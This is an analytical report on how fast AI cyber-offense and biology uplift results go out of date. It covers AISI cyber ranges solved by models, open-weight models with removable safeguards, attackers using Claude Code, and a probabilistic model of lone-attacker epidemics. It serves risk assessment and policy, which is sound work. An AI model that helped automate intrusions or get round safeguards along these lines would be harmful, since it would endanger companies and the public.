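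Nobody was watching the target systems either, and the agents lost nothing by making noise or mistakes. Sperisen and colleagues say that future tests need active defenders, and that tests of attack alone leave out what AI does for defence. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that attackers may gain more as the best AI gets more expensive to run, because a defender has to protect everything while an attacker can spend the same money on one weak point, but the retest provides no evidence for or against this.

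Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use the progress a different model had made on the same system, so at least one of the agents' solutions took less time and money than it would have from a clean start. RAND treats this as a finding about real attacks, since a company that cleans up only part of an intrusion may make the next one easier.

### Networks that take an expert days

RAND's challenges are short compared with a serious intrusion. To test longer attacks, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many computers. Its first large range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose steadily each time AISI multiplied the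 computing power the models could use, with no sign of levelling off. A result can therefore go out of date without a new model, if someone runs an old one with more computing power.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, stated that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's range "The Last Ones". In May, a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. Whether 6 in 10 counts as reliable is debatable, but the report's statement needed qualifying within months.

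AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two did so in every run they completed.

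| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The "five hours" in the headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true success rate as low as about 74%. Even that is far above GPT-5.6 Sol's result of no successes.

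AISI calls these results a floor, because a larger budget or a skilled human guide might improve on them. That is fair as a description of the models' skill, but the figures could easily be too high as a forecast of success against a real company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the reasons: AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, the network had automated protection but no security team, one of the standard Windows defences was off, and the software lacked recent updates. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* adds that a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the results are evidence only about delegating an attack to a model.

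*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, an outside company that evaluates the security risks of AI models, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on several kinds of task. The newer model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94%, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. On evading detection, it scored 52%, against 51% for the older model. Irregular also found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A network with an alert security team might hold out for longer than results from ranges without defenders suggest, because an attacker would have to avoid detection, and the newer model is hardly better at that.

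Other test results have become outdated at a similar pace. Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* describes two rounds of tests by the security company Forescout. In the first, 93% of models failed to develop an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. In the second, half of the 2026 models produced a simple exploit without help.

| Earlier result | Later result | Time between models |
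|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody finishes RAND's harder chains with a chatbot | Agents solve every challenge | About 6 months |
| No model finishes The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview finishes it | About 2 months |
| 93% of models fail at Forescout's exploit tasks | Half of the 2026 models write a simple exploit | About a year |

These cases probably exaggerate how quickly new models usually overtake a result, because tests that models still fail get little attention. But the cases include the most careful human trial in the field and the hardest tests a government institute could build.

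### Estimating when a result will expire

A time horizon gives a rough way to predict how long a result will last. It is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, with length measured by how long a human expert would take. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the success rate is 80%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. If the trend holds, the wait until models can usually complete a task is:

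months = doubling time × log₂(task length ÷ current horizon)

An eight-hour task is 30 times as long as a 16-minute horizon, a gap of about 4.9 doublings. Closing that gap would take just over three years at the November rate and just under two at the February rate. But by May 2026, less than eight months after the release of Sonnet 4.5, Claude Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the strongest model of its time, so this comparison somewhat overstates the formula's error, but a forecast based on the formula would still have been far too slow.

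AISI notes that six long tasks are very few, that human experts have timed only some of its tasks, and that it limits how much text a model may process on each one. That limit has a large effect. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate study by Lyptus Research, which found that models' horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. When Lyptus let GPT-5.3 Codex process ten million tokens instead of two million, its horizon at a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Raising the token limit fivefold thus lengthened the horizon about as much as ten months of progress at the measured rate.

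Published trials also lag behind the newest models. RAND's participants used models from August 2025 or earlier, and the report came out nine months later. In that time, the horizon would have roughly doubled at AISI's slower rate and nearly quadrupled at the faster one. Help Net Security reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as likely out of date.

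A null result for an old model is weak evidence about a new one, because the new model may succeed where the old one failed. A positive result usually holds for later models too, unless developers add safeguards or defenders fix the weakness. Estimates based on old trials will therefore tend to be too low, even if every trial was accurate at the time.

### When anyone can download the model

Open-weight models affect how quickly a new capability reaches attackers, because users can remove the models' safeguards and nobody can withdraw the models once they are released. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that they trail the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The most capable open-weight model AISI tested, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on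 cyber ranges.

Opus 4.6 was one of the models that solved RAND's challenges. If those challenges resemble AISI's short tasks more than its ranges, a model of similar ability could be downloaded in the month RAND published its retest. AISI met few refusals when it tested open-weight models, which were also cheaper to run. A long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

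Later figures are mostly similar. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the lag of GLM-5.3, a newer model. In December, the NCSC cited a lag of 4 to 6 months and expected open models comparable to Astra during 2027. The gap can look very different when measured in test scores. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) describes a British and American assessment from July in which the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. The lag in time is more useful for a forecast, because a large difference in scores can close within months when models are improving this fast.

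Two dates therefore matter when using a cyber result to estimate misuse. The first is when some closed model can do the task, which makes it available to attackers who can get past safeguards or steal access. The second, perhaps half a year later, is when people can run a model that does the task on their own computers, with no company monitoring them. A developer's safeguards can delay misuse between the two dates but have much less effect after the second.

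Attackers have already begun to delegate work to AI agents. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes a campaign in which attackers used Claude Code to build a partly autonomous agent. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the NCSC heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of that rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. But uplift trials can't detect a rise in the number of attempts, and because agents are so cheap, that rise may matter more than the effect the trials measure.

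### Whether biology results will age as fast

AISI warns against drawing conclusions about capabilities outside cybersecurity from its comparison of open-weight models. Biology differs in ways that should make results go out of date more slowly, at least for laboratory work.

The most important difference between cybersecurity and biology is how long it takes to learn from a mistake. An agent whose attack fails can see the error within seconds and try something else, while a novice whose cells die may wait days to find out. Suppose a hacking task takes a person 20 attempts of an hour each. An agent that needs 10 attempts of a minute each finishes in 10 minutes instead of 20 hours. If a laboratory task takes 20 attempts of a week each, better advice might also halve the number of attempts, but the work would still take 10 weeks because the cells would grow no faster. Agents are also easy to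 copy, whereas each additional experiment needs equipment, materials and a person to do the work.

But many tasks in biology are done at a computer, and results for those could become outdated almost as fast as in cybersecurity. They include the question sets, the written plans and part of the cloning task in Active Site's laboratory trial, where models gave people incorrect DNA sequences. In that trial's AI arm, 18% of participants succeeded at virus production and 5% at all three core tasks. If a newer model had removed every difficulty in cloning and changed nothing else, at most 18% could have completed all three, because everyone still had to produce the virus. A threefold increase would seriously change a misuse estimate, but more than four in five novices would still be unable to finish unless something improved or replaced their work at the bench.

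In cybersecurity, results jumped when models began to run commands themselves instead of advising people. Laboratory automation could bring a similar change to biology, with an agent that plans an experiment, sends instructions to a robotic laboratory and uses the measurements to plan the next one. A null result from novices working by hand would then no longer apply to anyone with access to such a laboratory, even if the novices were no more skilled than before.

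How soon this could happen depends on laboratories as well as models. Robots handle standardized work best, so tasks that rely on judging cells by eye or rescuing a failing experiment may be harder to automate, and experiments would still take days. Above all, the attacker would need the money to build a laboratory or access to somebody else's, where staff could refuse suspicious work. A hacker with an open-weight model and a rented computer faces no comparable check. Automation might therefore help legitimate researchers years before it helps a lone attacker, but a state programme could buy the machines and face no outside check.

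RAND spent less than $20 in model fees to find that its trial was out of date, but Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. A laboratory result could therefore be out of date long before anyone noticed, and it may look durable only because nobody has repeated the trial. A cheaper check would be to give an agent and an automated laboratory the same harmless tasks that Active Site gave its novices. This would measure delegation, as RAND's retest did, and would need no participants. If the agent completed the core sequence, forecasters would know that access to the laboratory had become the main obstacle, and that the novices' 5% success rate no longer limited what a customer of the laboratory could do.

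## Turning an uplift result into a yearly probability of attack

Calculating a yearly probability of attack requires a number for every step from ability to harm, not only for laboratory success. Righetti, at the AI governance non-profit GovAI, supplied numbers for all the steps in 2025. He estimated that the chance of a deliberate epidemic would rise from 0.15% a year to about 1.0%, or from once in about 670 years to once in about 100, if a trial found that AI enables ten more science graduates in every hundred to make a virus and if AI also helped with the rest of the plan.

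The model covers only "lone wolves", one to five people acting without direction from a terrorist organisation or a state. It leaves out states, larger groups, accidents and agents that don't spread between people, so Righetti thinks the result may be closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk from such AI. The model counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years, so its probabilities aren't directly comparable with forecasts of mass-casualty outbreaks, which use a threshold of 100,000 deaths.

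### Six factors and where they come from

The model multiplies six factors:

people with the means × laboratory success × operational success × attempts per person per year × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

The first five give the yearly probability of an epidemic, and the sixth converts it into deaths. The table shows Righetti's central values for a world without the new AI, with his 90% ranges in brackets.

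| Factor | Doctorate in laboratory biology | Science or engineering degree | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 (40,000–400,000) | 20 million (10–40 million) | 200 million (100–400 million) |
| Laboratory success | 20% (5–50%) | 1% (0.1–4%) | 0.05% (0.005–0.2%) |
| Operational success | 65% (40–100%) | 26% (10–70%) | 26% (10–70%) |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 (0.03–3) | 0.03 (0.003–0.3) | 0.01 (0.003–0.3) |
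| Chance of an epidemic after a release | 20% (10–40%) | 20% (10–40%) | 20% (10–40%) |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) |

The population figures are among the most reliable. American universities award about 2,600 relevant doctorates a year. Righetti multiplies this by 16 "effective" year groups (the 45 of working age, reduced because past classes were smaller and some skills are outdated), by the 60% of people who could afford the equipment, and by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. These figures multiply to about 87,000. Righetti's own calculation gives about 100,000, which he raised to 150,000 after comparing it with private sources.

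He knew of no published test of whether novices could succeed in the laboratory. An earlier panel of 12 experts had put the chance of success at 0–5% for novices and 55–75% for highly skilled people. A survey he ran with the Forecasting Research Institute implied about 1% for science graduates and 11% for people with doctorates. Error rates from fields such as surgery suggested 0.02% and 13%, but he used these only as a rough check.

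The 1% is an average over people who give up at different times. The median respondent thought that a science graduate would have a 0.8% chance of success after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Righetti assumes that, of those who put in one month, 16% stop between three and six months, 8% stop between six months and a year, and 8% continue for longer. A simplified version of his calculation is then:

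16% × 0.8% + 8% × 3.5% + 8% × 7% ≈ 1%

More than half of the total comes from the few people who keep trying for at least a year.

Operational success covers everything a well-equipped trial leaves out, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and avoiding the police. The summary tables label this row as the share of people who "would still be caught" or stopped, but the body of the report defines it as the share who get through. The definition in the body must be right, because Righetti gives people with doctorates the higher value, arguing that they can offer a more convincing reason for their work. Treating 65% and 26% as the chances of being stopped would leave today's probability almost unchanged, at 0.17%, but would raise the probability in the AI scenario to about 2.7%.

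The evidence for this factor comes from loose analogies. Of 48 recorded attempts by individuals to obtain a biological weapon, 10 succeeded (21%). Thieves succeeded in 18 of 23 sophisticated heists (78%), while 2 of 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War led to the president being injured (6%). Righetti also adjusts upwards for novices, because someone who can succeed in the laboratory is probably better than average at the other steps. He mentions 50% for such people in his text but uses 26% in his table. Using 50% would hardly affect today's figure but would raise the figure for the AI scenario to about 2.0%.

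The attempt rate, which counts people who would spend at least a month trying to make a virus as a weapon, is the most speculative of the six. Over 30 years, about two attackers with science degrees might have chosen a contagious agent if they could, or roughly 0.01 per million people per year. Righetti also uses plots to kill American presidents as a comparison, and these occur at a rate of about 0.1. Survey answers for science graduates ranged from 0.01 to 100, but he gave them less weight because he suspected that some respondents had misread the question. He settled on 0.03 per million, or one person in 33 million. However, an appendix to the same report gives one in a billion for an average person, about a thirtieth of that rate.

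Public records may also miss most attempts. The United States has had about eight publicly known cases involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years. But some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year set out to use it. If attempts to make a virus go unreported to the same extent, the true rate could be 30 times the recorded one.

Righetti's 20% chance that a release starts an epidemic is rounded up from 16%, the product of three estimates: a 40% chance that any known design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker chooses one, and an 80% chance that it then spreads despite countermeasures. He relied heavily on private conversations and withheld details that might help an attacker, so outsiders can't check this factor as closely as the others. The number of deaths comes from records of natural epidemics since 1600. Most of the averages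 he considered lie between 1 and 4.5 million, but they fall to between 0.4 and 1.1 million if he excludes epidemics that kill more than 100 million people.

### From 0.15% to about 1%

Multiplying the central values gives today's yearly probability for each group:

- Doctorates: 150,000 × 20% × 65% × 0.3 per million × 20% = 0.117%
- Science graduates: 20 million × 1% × 26% × 0.03 per million × 20% = 0.031%
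- Everyone else: 200 million × 0.05% × 26% × 0.01 per million × 20% = 0.005%

The total is 0.15%. About three-quarters of it comes from people with doctorates, whom trials with novices don't study.

In the AI scenario, Righetti raises the science graduates' laboratory success rate from 1% to 11%, the result of his imagined trial. He also assumes that the same AI would help everyone else, and that people without doctorates would attempt attacks twice as often because success had become more likely. The table adds these changes one at a time, using central values.

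| Change | Yearly probability of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Doctorates' laboratory success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.58% |
| Everyone else's laboratory success rises from 0.05% to 1% | 0.68% |
| Attempt rates double among people without doctorates | 1.13% |

Righetti's simulation gives 1.05% for the last row. If attempt rates stayed fixed, the probability would be 0.68%, so the doubling of attempt rates accounts for nearly half of the increase, and no uplift trial measures it. A trial with science graduates would directly measure only the first change, which accounts for about a third of the increase.

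The share of the increase attributed to attempt rates depends partly on the order of the rows. If attempt rates doubled before AI improved anyone's skills, the probability would rise only from 0.15% to 0.19%, since most of the additional attackers would fail. The two effects are large only when combined. Some people would plausibly be more willing to try if they expected to succeed, but the doubling is a judgement, not an estimate from data.

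The table omits operational success because Righetti leaves it unchanged. The few novices who could make a virus today are unusually capable. If AI enabled ordinary graduates to make one, the average person reaching this stage would be less capable, and a larger share would fail outside the laboratory. Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning would roughly cancel that decline. If it didn't, and operational success among people without doctorates fell to 20% (his rough figure for novices in general), the yearly probability of attack would still be 0.92%.

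To meet the threshold for this part of the scenario, AI-assisted plans would need an average score of 7 out of 9 from a panel of judges using RAND's scale. Internet-only teams scored 3.5 in the original study, and RAND found no significant difference between them and the teams with AI, so the AI models of 2023 were far from meeting the threshold.

### Averages, medians and expected deaths

Righetti's program draws a random value for each factor from its range, multiplies these values, and repeats this 100,000 times. He reports medians, so half of the runs give a higher number and half a lower one.

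Suppose a factor is equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100. Its median is 10, but its average is 37 because the one large value pulls it up. The product of two such independent factors has a median of 100 and an average of about 1,370. Someone who took the averages as central values and multiplied them would therefore get nearly 14 times the median.

Several of Righetti's central values are closer to averages than to medians. He puts the average epidemic at 2.5 million deaths, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. If the uncertainty is lognormal (a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies by the same amount), the median is about 1 million. Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 deaths a year, while his simulation gives 2,000.

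Adding the three groups together has the opposite effect. The simulated chances of an attack in a year are about 0.35% for people with doctorates, 0.1% for science graduates and 0.05% for everyone else. These add up to 0.5%, but he reports about 1% for all three together. Each group's chance is usually small but occasionally much larger, and a large value in at least one of the three groups is more likely than a large value in any particular group. The two effects happen to nearly cancel in the probability of an epidemic, so simple multiplication comes close to the simulated figures of 0.15% and 1.05%.

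Righetti reports that expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, but these figures are medians, and an expected value is ordinarily an average. Lognormal curves fitted to his ranges have averages of about 8,000 and 58,000 deaths a year. These averages are probably too high, because a lognormal curve gives some probability to impossibly large epidemics, but a policymaker who wants the average number of deaths should still use a figure above the published medians.

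### What the reviewers thought

Six subject specialists and five superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) reviewed the model in the spring of 2025 and entered their own values. They could also depart from the model's output if they thought it was wrong.

| | Without the new AI | With AI help in the laboratory and with operations |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
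| All eleven reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| The six specialists | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |

*Yearly probability of a lone-attacker epidemic. The reviewers' figures are medians of their answers.*

Righetti gives 0.1% and 0.6% as his own result on GovAI's web page about the report, but the report attributes those figures to the reviewers.

The reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before they answered, so the similarity is weaker support than it would be if they had answered independently. They also disagreed widely, which their medians don't show. For some factors, one reviewer's entire 90% range lay above another's. Four thought people with technical degrees were less likely than others to become violent extremists, while two thought they were more likely. This disagreement matters a good deal because people with doctorates account for most of today's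 estimated risk.

The specialist reviewers expected AI to cause a threefold increase, compared with Righetti's sevenfold, partly because they thought 350,000 people could carry out such an attack in the AI scenario, compared with his 981,000. Three reviewers also declined to raise the attempt rate, and one called an increase too speculative. With attempt rates fixed, the central values give 0.68%, close to the reviewers' 0.6%, but the match is partly a coincidence because the reviewers changed other factors too.

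### The ten-point threshold and the Active Site trial

The laboratory part of Righetti's scenario depends on a trial that nobody has run. The Active Site trial, on which he was a senior author, is the closest to it. In that trial, 4 of 77 people in the AI arm (5.2%) and 5 of 76 in the control arm (6.6%) completed the core tasks, a difference of −1.4 percentage points.

Newcombe's method, applied here to these counts, gives a 95% interval for the difference. It starts with a plausible range for each arm, which is 2.0% to 12.6% for the AI arm and 2.8% to 14.5% for the control arm. The upper end of the AI arm's range is 7.4 points above its observed rate, and the lower end of the control arm's is 3.7 points below its own. The method combines these two distances like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

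upper limit = −1.4 + √(7.4² + 3.7²) ≈ +7 points

The same calculation in the other direction gives a lower limit of about −10 points. An uplift of 10 points is therefore outside the interval, so chance does not easily explain why the result fell short of the threshold. But the two trials differ in almost every respect.

| | Righetti's threshold trial | Active Site trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 100 people with science degrees | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, 18% of them outside science |
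| Task | A virus about as complex as influenza, from start to finish | Separate core tasks, using a simpler and harmless virus |
| Time | Three months | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Materials | Participants buy their own, with $100,000 | Participants choose from a stocked inventory |
| Control arm | Internet and AI models of 2023 standard | Internet without AI |
| Contact with other people | Allowed, without mentioning the study | None |

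Some of these differences would make a 10-point uplift harder to reach. Fewer people in either arm would finish a more difficult task, and a control arm with 2023 models would already have some of AI's benefit. But more time could help the AI arm, whose members had generally got further when the Active Site trial ended. Graduates might also use AI better than undergraduates, though Hong and colleagues found no sign that previous experience in biology changed AI's effect on cell culture.

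The threshold trial would be too small to give a reliable answer. If the true success rates were 1% and 11% and the researchers split 100 people evenly between the two groups, a standard two-sided test would find a significant difference only about one time in three. Righetti's thought experiment avoids this problem by asking readers to assume that a second group replicates the result, but a developer running the trial would need several hundred participants.

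Another problem is that he applies the threshold trial's result to all would-be attackers. Participants in that trial would have three months, and paid participants would mostly stay to the end. But by his own estimate, only 32% of would-be attackers who put in one month would continue for three. If AI helped only those people, a 10-point uplift in the trial would raise success among all would-be attackers by about 3 points, and the first change in the scenario would bring the yearly probability to 0.25% instead of 0.47%. The 0.25% estimate may be too low, because people who persisted beyond three months might gain more than 10 points, and AI might keep discouraged people going.

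The Active Site result itself can be put into the model as a change in percentage points or as a ratio. If nothing else changed, the upper limit of +7 points would raise science graduates' success from 1% to 8% and the yearly probability of attack to 0.37%. The upper limit of the trial's risk ratio, 2.62, would raise their success only to 2.6% and the yearly probability to 0.20%. The results differ because the trial's control arm succeeded 6.6% of the time, while the model starts from 1%.

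The ratio is probably the better choice. Adding 7 points to a success rate of 1% would mean that AI made people eight times as likely to succeed, and the trial doesn't support an effect that large. Righetti's threshold is higher still, because going from 1% to 11% would make them eleven times as likely to succeed. The result suggests that the leading AI models of mid-2025 left novices close to the risk model's starting point, but it doesn't rule out that AI doubled their success rate, and it provides no estimate for people with doctorates.

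### From a trial to a deployed model

Righetti's 1.05% assumes that developers add no further safeguards. Hong and colleagues likewise gave participants models without safety classifiers. The risk from a model that customers actually use should be lower. A simple correction is:

deployed probability = probability without the new AI + increase from AI × share of the increase that safeguards fail to prevent

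If safeguards prevented 90% of the increase, the yearly probability would be 0.15% + 0.90% × 10% = 0.24%. No trial has measured the share that safeguards would prevent against determined attackers. It probably also varies between groups, because people with doctorates could more easily pass as legitimate researchers when using a chatbot or applying to a company for fuller access.

Open-weight models weaken the correction, since anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. Suppose that the leading closed model reaches Righetti's thresholds, that its safeguards prevent 90% of the increase, and that an equally capable open-weight model appears six months later. Over two years, the probabilities are:

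| Situation | Chance of an epidemic in two years |
|---|---|
| No safeguards | 2.1% |
| Safeguards on every equally capable model | 0.5% |
| Safeguards for six months, then an open-weight model | 1.7% |

In the third case, the closed model's safeguards reduce the two-year risk by only about a fifth. The six-month delay comes from comparisons in cybersecurity, and the delay in biology could be longer, particularly if developers filter dangerous material out of the training data. Righetti lists such filtering as one measure, along with classifiers and controlled access, and notes that researchers are also working on protections for open models.

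Protections outside the AI model last longer than those on the model itself. If DNA synthesis companies screened orders well enough to halve the chance of operational success, the yearly probability in the scenario would fall from 1.05% to about 0.5%, whichever AI the attacker used. The months before an open-weight model catches up are therefore more useful if governments and laboratories spend them strengthening this screening.

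### A model of cybercrime

Murray and colleagues developed their four-factor method at the French non-profit SaferAI. SaferAI then applied it in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which models nine kinds of cyberattack. The paper divides each attack into steps, and specialists estimate how an AI system with a given score on hacking tests would change each factor. Language models acting as specialists produce further estimates. A simulation then combines the estimates, as in Righetti's model.

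An invented example shows the main difference between the two fields. Suppose 100 criminal groups each attack 50 companies a year, succeed 10% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success. The yearly loss is $500 million. If AI raised the number of attacks per group to 75 and the success rate to 12%, the loss would be $900 million. The higher success rate alone would have added only $100 million, so a trial that measured only success would have missed the other $300 million of the increase.

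With thousands of attacks a year, investigators could check such a forecast within months, although they would have to allow for victims who never report an attack. By contrast, the chance of a decade without a lone-attacker epidemic would be about 90% under Righetti's scenario and 98.5% at today's estimated rate, so ten years without one would barely help distinguish between the two.

The cyber models are weaker at estimating how much AI helps an attacker, which is where trials are most useful. A score on a hacking test shows what an AI system can do with set problems, and specialists have to guess how much that would help a criminal. Trials with human participants, such as the one RAND ran on simulated cyberattacks, measure this help directly, but specialists can update their estimates without recruiting anyone, which is useful when the technology changes fast. The cyber models have better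 evidence on attempts and damage, but it concerns ordinary crime. A cyberattack that caused a national catastrophe would be nearly as unprecedented as a man-made epidemic, so past losses from extortion would be a poor guide to it.

### Can anyone put a number on terrorism?

Engineers developed this kind of calculation for machinery, and critics doubt that it suits terrorism. A valve's failure rate hardly depends on what engineers believe about it, but a terrorist can look for the weakness that defenders have ignored. Brown and Cox argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysis* (2011), which Righetti cites, that an attacker acts on different information from the defender, so even careful experts may assign the wrong probabilities. Righetti's model includes only one response to AI from would-be attackers, a doubled attempt rate. That assumption is easy to see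 and change, but the model doesn't predict what an attacker would do after defenders improved one part of their system.

Attackers' intentions also change too quickly for a historical average to be reliable. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. A widely reported biological attack could inspire imitators in the same way, although COVID-19 apparently didn't make biological weapons more attractive to al-Qaeda or Islamic State. Righetti's ranges for the attempt rate span a factor of about a hundred, which allows for some of this change, but a single yearly average can't represent attacks that inspire one another.

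Critics can also point out that similar models have produced very different answers. Matthew Bunn and John Mueller both estimated the risk of nuclear terrorism by multiplying a series of probabilities, and Bunn found the risk alarming while Mueller found it negligible. Defenders usually reply that an explicit model shows where people disagree, and Righetti's clearly does. People who dispute only his attempt rate can enter their own in a public web version of the model, and can see that another laboratory trial is unlikely to settle the disagreement.

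Multiplying a long chain of factors can give a probability that is too low or too high. People tend to judge each step separately and forget that someone who has passed the earlier ones is probably unusually capable, which makes the result too low. Righetti warned his reviewers about this. Leaving out a step makes the result too high. One reviewer objected that making a virus isn't the same as having a weapon, and that state programmes had to do much more work to keep their pathogens stable. Righetti also asked for a separate overall judgement, which gives people a chance to correct for both errors but relies on the same intuition that the model was meant to constrain.

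Specialists in risk analysis who accept these objections often recommend a "semi-quantitative" approach, in which numbers supplement a written account of the threat. That seems right for lone-attacker epidemics, because some of the model's results are much more robust than others. If every attempt rate were ten times too high, AI would still multiply the risk by seven. But the yearly probability would rise from 0.015% to 0.105%, an increase of 0.09 percentage points, instead of from 0.15% to 1.05%, an increase of 0.9 points.

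The calculation is still useful even though the evidence doesn't yet show which of those two increases is more accurate. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, even the smaller increase of 0.09 percentage points amounts to more than 2,000 expected deaths a year, so a cheap safeguard that prevented most of the increase would be worth having at either figure. Restrictions that also kept many medical researchers from using the model would be harder to justify at the lower figure.

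## How forecasters revised their estimates after a trial

Researchers can ask people to estimate the final probability directly, before and after seeing a trial's result, instead of multiplying separate factors. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, has run two relevant surveys. The first asked how risk would change if AI reached certain abilities. The second asked people to predict the result of the Active Site laboratory trial, then reconsider their risk estimates once they knew it. The median estimate of yearly risk before any condition or result was given was 0.3% in both surveys, but they had different participants and defined the event differently, so their results don't form one continuous series.

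### A condition that soon came true

Between December 2024 and February 2025, FRI asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. FRI then described 13 abilities that tests in early 2026 might show AI to have, and asked for a new estimate under each. These are conditional forecasts, meaning probabilities of one event on the assumption that another has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

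| Scenario | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. FRI also asked about AI that enables only 10% of non-experts to synthesise influenza, and the two protective measures together again brought the estimated risk back close to 0.3%.

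The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. The experts gave the influenza scenario a slightly lower risk than the virology test scenario, though it would seem much more alarming because it assumes that half of all non-experts can actually make the virus, while the test measures only whether a model can answer questions. Perhaps they thought that a model as good as top virologists would also help experts, or would soon do much more than answer questions. Or they may have treated several different scenarios as "AI is now dangerous" and given roughly the same answer to each. If so, the fivefold increase is only a rough measure of their concern.

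The experts judged that the two protective measures would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI added, or nearly nine-tenths, but nobody has measured this effect. The estimate also assumes safeguards that aren't yet in place, including a rule that leading models must stay closed. Anyone can now download models that are only months behind the leaders in cybersecurity. Compulsory screening may be closer to being in place, as Homeland Security News Wire lists a report in *Science* that the United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA.

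The virology condition came true almost immediately. In April 2025, FRI and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 matched a top team of virologists. The full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that the median respondent had expected this only after 2030. TIME reports that the forecasters hadn't known SecureBio was already testing models for this ability. It stated in its headline that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely.

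### Wrong about novices and wrong about AI

FRI began its second survey after Active Site contacted it in August 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Before the results were available, they predicted how many novices in each arm would complete all three core laboratory tasks.

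| Median forecast | Control arm | AI arm | AI arm ÷ control arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

*The median biosecurity expert's forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The last column divides one median by the other, so it may not match any individual's expectation.*

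The median forecast for the AI arm was 27%, about 22 percentage points too high. If the median forecaster had known that 6.6% of the control arm would succeed, and had still expected AI to multiply success by 2.25, the forecast would have been about 15%. So about 12 points of the error came from overestimating unaided novices, and the other 10 from overestimating how much AI would help.

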